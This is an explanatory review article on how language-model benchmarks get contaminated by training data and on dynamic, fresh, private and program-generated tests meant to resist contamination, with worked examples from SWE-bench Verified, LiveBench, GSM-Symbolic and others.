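# Dynamic, multi-turn and contamination-resistant evaluation of language models

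## Why a fixed test stops measuring ability

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that the questions and answers are the same for every model and every run. Such a test measures ability only if its questions were not in the model's training data. They often are, because developers train models on text from all over the internet, where researchers also publish their benchmarks. A high score may then reflect little more than memorization. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test questions, answers or close variants, so that the score overstates ability.

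Much recent work on testing tries to avoid the problems of a fixed test. In a dynamic benchmark, researchers replace, generate or alter the questions between runs or during a run. In a multi-turn test, the model answers several times, and each new input depends on what the model did before.

### How the questions get into the training data

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a static benchmark as a set of inputs X, a set of expected outputs Y and a scoring function S that compares a model's outputs with Y. In MATH, a widely used collection of competition mathematics problems, X is the problems, Y is the worked solutions, and S checks whether the model's final answer is equivalent to the reference answer. Because none of these change after publication, the test is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but its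 questions also have years to spread into training data.

Test questions can enter training data in several ways, most obviously through web scraping. A developer who collects billions of pages for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, will probably collect some benchmarks along with them. Blocking the original file is not enough, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on smaller, selected sets of examples, some of which may closely resemble test questions. Contamination can also spread less visibly through synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another, because a contaminated model can reproduce test material in its output.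 Outsiders usually cannot check for any of this, because many companies keep their training data secret.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two forms of contamination. In exact contamination, the same item appears in the training data and in the test. Their example is the instruction "Write a Python function to check if a number is prime". In syntactic contamination, the two versions have the same meaning but differ through changed punctuation, synonyms or a paraphrase. Their example is the same instruction preceded by a sentence telling the model that it is a helpful Python assistant. Some researchers doubt that this second form counts as contamination, since a model that solves a reworded problem may be reasoning rather than recalling the answer, and it is hard to tell which. The difference matters when cleaning a training corpus, because a search for identical text will miss the reworded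 copy.

### What a leaked test does to the score

To measure the effect of test leakage, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately added a test to models' training data. They trained dozens of models from scratch using the architecture of Qwen 3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, each with all 5,000 problems and their solutions, into training text from educational web pages. They kept the total amount of text constant for each model size, so extra copies replaced web text.

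Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test set scored about as badly as models trained without it. At around a hundred copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens (words or word fragments) long, so a hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest model's.

Smaller leaks left a trace as well, though not in the score. The team also measured loss, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the reference solutions. For each number of copies R they fitted a curve that relates loss to the computing power C spent on training:

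L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

The term E(R) is the floor, the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used. The floor was 3.594 for clean training text and 0.0347 with 316 leaked copies. A single copy brought almost all the models below the floor for clean text, so it lowered their loss more than unlimited clean training would have, provided that the fitted curve holds far beyond the small models it was based on.

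Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one with reworded text and the same numbers, and one with the same wording and different numbers. On both, the contaminated models fell back to the level of the clean ones, which was practically zero, so the gain had come from memorising the text verbatim. This may not hold for large models. Models this small cannot do competition mathematics at all, so they could rely only on memory. A model with real mathematical ability might benefit more from a half-memorised solution, including on a reworded problem.

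Training after a leak also changes a model's loss on the test. When the team continued training on fresh text, up to sixteen times the standard amount, the loss on MATH fell for clean models and rose for heavily contaminated ones, since the new text diluted the leaked part. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than ten leaked copies, made no difference at ten and raised the loss above that. On problems with altered numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions, which suggests that the heavily contaminated models learned some mathematics while losing some memorised solutions. These changes in loss do not translate directly into points on the test.

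The effect of a leak also depends on the sampling temperature the tester chooses, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the model always outputs the most probable token. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At 1.0, models trained on a thousand copies of the test lost up to 97% of their score and ended level with the clean models, while models trained on ten copies or fewer lost about half. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

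The reason is that a model reciting a solution has to get every token right, so its chances multiply. For most of the models, the loss on token number t followed the pattern E + A · t^(−α), where E is again a floor: the further the recitation gets, the easier the next token becomes. Adding this up over a solution of T tokens gives the approximate probability of a complete recitation:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) · (T^(1−α) − 1))

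If E is clearly above zero, each further token multiplies the model's chance of success by a constant factor below one, so long recitations hardly ever succeed. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the losses add up to a finite total, and the model can recite a solution of any length with a fixed chance of success. If E is close to zero and α is 1 or below, recitation works for a while and then breaks down. A higher temperature reduces the effective α, so it can make a model that recites reliably start to fail on long solutions.

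This suggests that running the same test at several temperatures is a simple way to check for contamination. But a drop in score alone doesn't prove contamination, because nearly clean models also lost half their score.

The team also found that a widely used program for scoring MATH had been giving the benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70%. A fixed test can fail because of faulty scoring as well as leaks, and in the best-documented real case it failed in both ways.

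### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a test of programming ability that OpenAI released in August 2024. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then edits the code. It passes if the edited code passes a set of hidden tests. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, three developers vetted each task, and the remaining error rate is an estimated 5–10%. For a year and a half, AI companies quoted their models' scores on the benchmark at nearly every major release.

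OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems that push the score in opposite directions.

One cause was that models had seen the tasks in training, which raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they could reproduce. For some tasks, all three produced the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Google's Gemini 3 Flash output the exact line that the fix had changed when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from it.

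The other cause was tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. OpenAI had engineers review the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which is already well above Epoch AI's estimate. Nobody audited the other 362 tasks. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description does not mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description omitted.

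The two causes, exposure and faulty tasks, also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't mention. The model named the parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly the software version that introduced it, so exposure had supplied the detail missing from the description. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found a similar pattern in another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Parts of the code whose tests depended on an unstated name or file path failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts, and such tests favoured systems that reproduced the original project's names. Removing these tests left the overall ranking largely unchanged, so they had distorted the scores more than the ranking.

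OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found much less evidence of memorisation there. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding footnotes about memorisation to their own results. Using newer questions had reduced exposure for a while but had not made the marking more reliable.

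### Protecting a fixed test

Researchers have tried to keep static benchmarks usable in several ways. The simplest is to put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the benchmark's files. Developers can filter out any document that contains the string, and a model that outputs it has very probably trained on those files. This method only works if developers cooperate. Encryption depends less on their cooperation because scrapers collect only scrambled text, but someone has to keep the key secret, and the protection is lost if it leaks.

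Other benchmarks publish the questions but withhold the answers. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older tests of language understanding, do this and score researchers' submissions centrally. Outsiders therefore cannot study errors in detail or check the marking. That seems a serious drawback after SWE-bench Verified, where engineers found the faults because they could read the tests.

To detect contamination after the fact, investigators search the training data for passages that overlap with the test, or look for suspicious behaviour in the model, such as unusually low loss on the test questions or better results on the original wording than on a paraphrase. Companies rarely release the training data needed for the search, and Chen and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind the behavioural checks may not hold for every model and task. In experiments with KIEval, a system in which one model interviews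 another, loss-based detection failed on models that had been fine-tuned on the test.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing test data that a model can answer but not learn from. When a model processes a question, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and stores them in a cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the question for every word of its answer. The researchers would publish this cache and one other internal state instead of the question. A model needs only these to start answering, but training requires the text itself, because models are trained to predict each token from the ones before it.

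Storing test questions in a model's cache is an ingenious idea with many open problems. A cache fits only the model that produced it, so evaluators would have to translate it for every other model, with some loss of accuracy. Attackers have reconstructed questions from such caches, although this works much less well on the attention designs now common. It may be easier to ask the model to repeat a question, since a model that can answer from its cache can presumably do that too. Caches also take up a lot of storage, with 100,000 tokens requiring about 50 gigabytes for one 7-billion-parameter model, or 350 megabytes after heavy compression. The paper acknowledges that the method is poorly suited to conversations and tasks in a changing environment, because later inputs do not exist until the model has acted.

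### Changing the test instead

A dynamic benchmark gives up on keeping the questions fixed. Chen and colleagues define it as a dataset D, with its inputs, expected outputs and scoring function, together with a transformation T. The version in use at time t is

D_t = T_t(D)

T might change the numbers in existing problems, reword them, or add recently written problems. D can also be empty, in which case T creates the whole test.

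The definition guarantees only that the test changes. If T can produce only a small number of distinct questions, two versions will overlap, and a model trained on one will already have seen part of the other. Chen and colleagues call this overlap collision and measure it as the average number of questions two versions share, divided by the size of D.

Fresh questions and multiple turns are separate properties, and neither guarantees that a test resists contamination. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects new problems from programming contests, but in its basic form the model answers each one only once. Contests also reuse old problems, so a recently published question may not be new. A public program can generate new questions indefinitely, but a developer can train a model on its output.

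Using several turns does not guarantee resistance to contamination either. AgentBench has a model work through many steps in a command line, a database or a game, but its tasks are fixed. SWE-bench Verified is also multi-turn when Epoch AI runs it, with the model often issuing many commands and using each result to decide what to do next, yet its tasks leaked. A well-guarded secret exam may resist contamination for years, even if its questions are old and the model answers each in a single turn. Resistance has to come from a specific feature, such as secrecy or a supply of questions too varied to memorise. The surest way to test a design's resistance is to contaminate a model deliberately and see whether its score changes.

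## Tests drawn from new or hidden material

The most direct way to keep a question out of a model's training data is to write it after that data ends. Many developers publish a training cutoff, the date of the newest text a model learned from. If testers use only material published after this date, the model cannot have seen the exact questions. Testers can also keep the questions secret, in which case their age matters less. With either method, the model may still have learned the facts or ideas behind the answers.

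### Matching questions to the cutoff

Programming contests suit the date rule because they produce new problems every week, each with a known date. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 problems that LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces published between May 2023 and May 2024. The tester scores a model only on problems from a window of dates that starts after the model's cutoff. A fair comparison of several models needs a window that starts after the latest of their cutoffs. If a developer has not published a cutoff, the tester uses the model's release date instead.

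The model's program is marked automatically and passes if it gives the right output on every hidden test, about 17 per problem. Where a website did not publish its tests, the researchers mostly had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generate test inputs. Each model makes ten attempts per problem, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. In other tasks based on the contest material, the model repairs its own failed program after seeing the error, or predicts what a program will output.

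Comparing a model's scores on problems from different months can also reveal contamination. A DeepSeek base model released around September 2023 solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. GPT-4o's score also fell on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff. Codestral, a coding model, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no such drop over the same months, which suggests that the later problems weren't simply harder. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly level, so the affected models had probably trained on LeetCode problems in particular.

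The date rule excludes all 511 of these problems for any model with a cutoff after May 2024, so testing such a model requires a new collection.

### Replacing questions on a schedule

LiveBench gives every model the same set of questions and keeps changing the set. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) plan to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test turns over in roughly six months. They choose the oldest and easiest tasks to replace. They withhold new questions for a month before publishing them, which keeps about a sixth of the test private at any time.

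The test has about 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Many are based on recent material. For example, the model has to correct typos inserted into the abstract of a new paper, put the shuffled sentences of a new film's synopsis back in order, or summarise a recent newspaper article within a word limit. Mathematics questions come from recent competitions, with the wording and the order of the answers changed. Other tasks, such as logic puzzles that a program generates, do not depend on new material.

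LiveBench needs no human or AI judge because a program can check every answer. The overall score is the average of the category scores, and each category score is an average over tasks. Each score applies to a particular release. Testers can go back to an earlier release with Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a ready-made version of the test that accepts a release date as a setting.

White and colleagues report on the first two updates, which were smaller than the schedule suggests. The first added 90 questions and the second replaced 132. Average scores fell by about 1.2% and the ranking barely changed, which is unsurprising because most of the questions stayed the same.

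The best model in their results, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 64.7%. LiveBench has grown since then. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers support claims of record performance, analysed 58 models on 21 LiveBench tasks in seven categories. In August 2026 AnotherWrapper's *LiveBench Leaderboard* listed GPT-5.5 at 80.7% and GPT-5.4 at 80.3%. It ranked o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, first at 84.6%, so its scores probably came from different releases of the benchmark.

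Replacing a sixth of the questions leaves the rest public, some of them for months. A developer who gathers training data shortly before launching a model can collect many of them unintentionally. White and colleagues later changed the description of their benchmark in the paper's subtitle from "contamination-free" to "contamination-limited".

### Using each test only once

A stricter approach is to discard the whole test after one use. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, a system that builds a new test every six months from papers recently posted on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. The team keeps the test private while scoring the models, then publishes it and marks it as expired. The team modeled this on the one-time pad, a cipher that is secure only if nobody reuses a key.

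A program makes the questions by cutting up passages from the papers. In sequencing questions, the model being tested chooses the correct order for shuffled sentences. In cloze questions, it chooses which sentences fill the gaps in a passage, and in prediction questions, it chooses the true continuation from several options. The answer comes from the original text, so nobody has to write one. Across 32 versions of the computer science test generated from the same papers, Llama 3 8B's scores had a standard deviation of less than one point.

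Liang and colleagues also wanted to measure how far public benchmarks overstate ability. Their "rugged score" compares a model's results on public and private tests:

RS = 2 · average of (p − q) / (p + q) + 2 · (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Here p and q are the model's scores on a public and a private test from the same field, and the average runs over all such pairs. P and Q are its average scores on the public and private tests that have no counterpart. A model that does equally well on public and private tests gets 0. If its public scores are all about 1.7 times its private ones, it gets 1, which the researchers call an overestimation of 100%. The 14 models compared scored between 0.48 and 1.41, and the highest values were in Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen families.

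These figures probably exaggerate the effect of contamination, because low private scores raise the rugged score whatever their cause. Putting sentences in order is a different task from answering exam questions, and a model with clean training data might also find it harder. The answer format seems to have lowered scores too. The researchers cut answers off after 50 tokens and accepted only exact matches. Phi-3-Mini got 3–7% of the sequencing questions right, and Phi-4-Reasoning, which works through a problem before answering, got about 2%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so these models must often have failed to give a usable answer.

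The published results come from an edition labelled 2024b, but some of the tested models, including Claude Sonnet 4, came out in 2025. These later models may have trained on the source papers, though not on the questions.

### New claims, old facts

Even a test built from material published after a model's training cutoff can cover things the model already knows. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in fact-checking, where a model searches the web for evidence and decides whether a claim is true. It compares 491 claims from AVeriTeC, an established benchmark whose newest claim dates from October 2020, with 901 claims from fact-checks published between October and December 2025.

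The study uses a broader definition of contamination than usual. A claim counts as contaminated if the model already knows the evidence that settles it, even if it has never seen the claim. To measure this, the researchers had six models write a fact-checking article on each claim from memory. GPT-4o mini then extracted the separate pieces of evidence from this article and from the one by a human fact-checker. An algorithm paired the pieces one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible, which gave each claim a score:

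s = (1/n) · max Σ f(model's evidence, human's evidence)

The function f measures the similarity of a pair, and n is the number of pieces in the human article, so every piece the model misses lowers the score. The researchers calculated f in three ways, one that compares words and two that compare meaning. In their strictest count, they flagged a claim only if it passed the threshold on all three. The thresholds are rough. On a sample of 180 claims, the two that compare meaning matched human judgments 76% and 82% of the time.

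All six models showed less knowledge of the newer claims, but the difference was modest. Average scores fell by 3–5 percentage points on the word measure and 6–11 on the two meaning measures. GPT-5.2 fell from 65.3% to 54.1% on one of the meaning measures. Some of the remaining resemblance is unavoidable, since any two articles about the same claim will be similar. Even so, the strict count flagged 17.1% of the late-2025 claims for GPT-5.2 and 29.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with the other models in between.

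The flagged claims show why. One, published in November 2025, was about a law on emergency medical care that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986. Another was about an English town that cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks in 2022 to avoid disturbing a walrus. A third, that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028, was new, but a model can reject it by combining two old facts, that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

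Waiting longer after the cutoff does not solve this problem. GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023, two years before the claims appeared, yet the strict count flagged 23% of them for this model, a higher share than for GPT-5.2.

He and colleagues then let the models search the web and compared their accuracy on flagged and unflagged claims. All six did better on the flagged ones, by 5 to 11 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. The models' ranking also differed between the two sets. On a measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight, Gemini 3 Flash led on the flagged claims and GPT-5.2 led on the rest. Some of the gap may not come from memory, because well-documented facts are also easier to look up. Removing every doubtful claim would leave only 154 of the 901, the ones that were clean for all six models on all three measures.

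How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A correct answer from memory should earn credit on a test of legal knowledge, but it doesn't demonstrate research skill. Contest problems raise a similar difficulty, since a recently published problem may need only a familiar trick.

The date rule also depends on a reliable cutoff, and neither DeepSeek-V3.2 nor Qwen3.5 has a published one. Qwen3.5 had the most flagged claims, and He and colleagues suspect that its training data may extend into late 2025. Using the release date instead is safer, but then nobody can test a model on the day it comes out.

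Finally, these tests need people to keep supplying new material. Some projects manage this for a while. LiveMathematicianBench, a monthly series of multiple-choice questions based on new mathematics papers, was still being updated in March 2026. But XFACTA, a live fact-checking benchmark, was last updated in August 2025, which is one reason He and colleagues had to collect their own claims.

### Keeping the questions secret

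Tests can also draw on a private question bank, which doesn't need a steady supply of news. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) built one from Chinese university exams, about two-thirds of them postgraduate entrance exams and the rest undergraduate finals. The Fudan University team says on its website, LLMEval, that it looked for exam papers that were not publicly available. Reviewers approved 78,009 questions, and a language model expanded these to more than 220,000. For instance, it turned a four-option multiple-choice question into four questions, each about whether one option is correct.

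Each run draws 1,000 questions at random, about 100 from each of ten disciplines such as law, medicine and engineering. Within a discipline, the mix of question types and subfields matches the question bank. To make cheating harder, the system sends one question at a time in a fixed order, removes the answers from the data it transmits, and blocks requests for extra questions or second attempts. Models from the same company also get different questions each time. GPT-4o marks each answer from 0 to 3, in close agreement with human experts, and the total becomes a score out of 100.

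The team tested 59 models between 2023 and the end of 2025. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro came first with 93.7, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 91.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 91.1. GPT-5 scored 87.9, and Llama 2 7B, from 2023, scored 23.6. Models tended to do worst in literature, medicine and military science. In a sample of wrong answers, 47.7% came from missing knowledge and 39.8% from misunderstanding the question.

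Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau at around 90 to limits in how current models store knowledge. Faulty questions or inconsistent marking would produce the same plateau, so the scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

To check whether models had already seen the questions, the team blanked out parts of 1,000 questions from each benchmark and gave six models three attempts to fill them in. Five of the six completed fewer questions from the private bank than from C-Eval, a public Chinese benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 179 from the private bank and 224 from C-Eval. But it also completed 179 from the English part of AGIEval, another public benchmark, and two other models completed fewer from that part than from the private bank. Models can also guess some missing words from context, so the test is weak evidence that they had not seen the private questions. The team's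 ranking of the models also differed from the public benchmarks' rankings, but this comparison covered only six models and the correlations were not statistically significant.

A private bank also requires trust, since outsiders cannot check its questions for errors. The bank is not secret from everyone either, because when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives 1,000 questions in every run. Giving the developer different questions next time helps, but the bank holds almost three versions of each original on average, so a later sample may include close variants of earlier questions.

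Zhang and colleagues have since published the entire bank. Outsiders can now inspect it, but developers can also train on it, so drawing questions at random offers little protection. For LLMEval-Logic, a later test of logical reasoning, the team reports that it released 80% of the questions and kept 20% private. If the two parts are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public part has probably trained on it.

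## Questions generated by a program

A published question bank loses much of its value, but a program can write new questions at any time. The test's designers write rules for making a question and working out its answer, and each run of the program produces new questions. Testers don't have to wait for new exams or news stories to draw questions from, and they can adjust the difficulty. The method suits mathematics, logic and puzzles best, because a program can compute the answers. Its main weakness is that questions from the same program resemble each other, so a model can learn how to answer them without having seen any question in the test.

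### Templates with variable slots

The simplest generator is a template, a question with slots in place of its names and numbers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems. In one of the originals, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, which makes 62 toys in all. The model has to work out how many balls came in the tube. The template replaces the numbers with variables, so the answer becomes

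balls = total − (x + y + z)

Each variable has a range of allowed values, and the template can add conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. A program picks values that meet the conditions and calculates the answer.

The team, most of whom work at Apple, wrote 100 templates and generated 50 versions of each. They manually read ten versions of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They divided the 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each with one version of every template, and compared 25 models' scores on these sets with their scores on the 100 original questions.

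A model's score varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to an average of 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

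Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into training data. They also concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The models they tested date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The dispute over the scores still matters because anyone who compares old questions with generated ones faces the same problems.

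### Why scores fell on GSM-Symbolic

Some of the drop may be chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov make this objection in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), published by a machine learning conference. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, the number of correct answers has a variance of

N · p · (1 − p)

For a score of 88 out of 100, this gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is less than twice that, so it could easily be luck.

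The three critics tested each model separately and found a statistically significant difference for only four of the 25. One of these, Llama 3 8B, did better on the new questions. Two of the four results are doubtful because the scores behind them look like copying errors. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have identical scores on the new questions, down to the decimal, although their scores on the originals differ by 13 points. The same is true of the two versions of Gemma 7B, another of the four. When the critics pooled seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a real decline (p = 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest).

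Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. Their own test had found most of the drops significant, but it treated the score on the 100 originals as exact. They accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it contains, so it makes no sense to assume a fixed chance of success on each question. Gemma 2 9B failed this standard because it solved some original problems but got renamed versions of them wrong. That is a fair criticism of the model's reliability, but it isn't evidence of contamination, because a model can also make occasional mistakes on problems it has never seen in any form.

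The new questions may also be harder. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so the program cannot produce the original problem, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated how often two models would get all three arithmetic steps right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with these ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. That difference is nearly as large as the model's whole drop on the benchmark, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

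Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this problem was minor because models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. In Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.3% of the equations were correct on the new questions, against 98.9% on GSM8K. If a problem takes four equations and any mistake spoils the answer, the gap in correct answers would be about two points. The model's score fell by eight points, so arithmetic explains only part of the drop.

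Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tried to separate these causes by running 20 of the models again. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty, so that 50 versions of one problem don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The researchers also measured how large the numbers in each question were by adding up their logarithms:

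γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. After the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

The cause seems to differ from model to model. The drop for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer. Długosz and colleagues could explain the drops for Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral only by patterns learned from training data. The other models may still be contaminated, because a comparison with only 100 original questions can miss a moderate drop.

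The most striking result in the original paper came from GSM-NoOp, a variant that adds an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem about the total number of kiwis someone picked over three days, the added remark is that five of them were smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini's fell from 85% to 18%.

Some of these remarks may have been ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, repeats the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its remarks, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and the models' scores dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose remark a reasonable person might include in the calculation, which left 117 of 945. On these, scores fell by at most two points, which was not statistically significant. A more lenient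 filter that kept 36% of the questions gave the same result. Apple's unreleased remarks may have been clearer than the ones Opus 4.6 wrote.

### Random graphs turned into word problems

A template changes the details of a problem but keeps its structure. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, generate the structure as well. Their program builds a random graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop, and then describes it in words. For arithmetic, the graph is a tree. The points at the bottom get random numbers from 1 to 10, and every other point gets an operation that combines the points below it. A small tree might look like this:

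- a = 4, b = 6, c = 9, d = 2
- e = a + b
- f = c − d
- g = e × f

The program writes a sentence for each point, such as "The value of a is 4" or "The value of e is derived by adding the values of a and b", and then a question asking for the value of g. It computes the answer from the bottom up, getting 10 for e, 7 for f and 70 for g. It can put the sentences in logical, reverse or random order, and add irrelevant ones.

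Two settings control the difficulty. Depth is the number of levels in the tree, and width is the number of points that feed into each operation. The example has a depth of 3 and a width of 2. A full tree with depth d and width w has w^(d−1) starting numbers and (w^(d−1) − 1) / (w − 1) operations, which gives the following sizes for DyVal's four levels:

| Level | Depth | Width | Starting numbers | Operations |
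|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| D4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

D4 has fewer starting numbers than D3 but needs a longer chain of steps. In experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo, extra depth lowered accuracy more than any other change to the trees. The same method produces logic problems if the points are true or false and the operations are AND, OR and NOT. With a more general graph, the program can generate questions about whether one point can be reached from another.

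Zhu and colleagues tested eight models on seven such tasks. GPT-4 did best, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in arithmetic fell by 23% between D1 and D4. Four models, including WizardMath-13B and phi-1.5, scored zero on every task, although those two had done well on established benchmarks. The researchers suspected contamination or poor training data. But some tasks have only two possible answers, true or false, so random guessing would be right about half the time. A score of zero suggests that these models didn't give their answers in the required format.

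### Puzzles with a solver

A third kind of generator produces puzzles and uses a separate program, a solver, to find the answers. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is one such generator, with 44 tasks, some in several forms, for a total of 117 variations. The 29 easy tasks include adding, sorting and counting. In the five medium tasks, the model continues number sequences. The ten hard tasks are puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

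For each question, the generator takes a few settings, such as the size of the puzzle, and a random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. One question might be to place four queens on a four-by-four chessboard so that none attacks another. The solver finds both solutions to this puzzle, and the marking program accepts either. Accepting either avoids a fault of SWE-bench Verified, whose tests rejected some correct answers.

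Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models. The best was GPT-5, which scored 97.3% on the easy tasks, 81.7% on the medium ones and 71.7% on the hard ones. The best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 93.3%, 75.3% and 59.4%. GPT-5 was allowed to use tools, for example to run code, and without them its average fell from 83.6% to 66.8%. The smaller GPT-5-nano fell further, from 82.0% to 38.1%. A ranking that mixes models with and without tools therefore doesn't compare them on equal terms. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

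On some puzzles, accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size. Models solved 80–90% of four-by-four Sudokus but less than 10% of nine-by-nine ones. Most open models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with up to five disks but failed with six or more.

Srivastava and colleagues also argue that fixed tests overstate ability, because models that score above 90% on tests such as GSM8K get only about 50% on comparable generated tasks. But the generated tasks, such as Sudoku, aren't new versions of GSM8K problems. The gap between the scores shows that the tasks differ in difficulty, but can't show how much of the GSM8K score comes from memory.

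### Keeping the difficulty constant

A longer answer can lower the score even if the method stays the same. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts and the eight-disk puzzle in only 8%. The score would fall because the longer puzzle gives the model more opportunities to make a mistake, but the drop could be misread as a loss of reasoning ability.

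Extra text has a similar effect if it adds a step. In one GSM-Symbolic template, the task is to calculate the cost of a phone call whose price per minute drops after ten minutes. A harder version adds a second price drop, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. Across all the templates, GPT-4o's average accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 93.9% and then 88.0% on the harder versions, but Gemma 2 9B's fell from 79.1% to 68.1% and then 41.8%.

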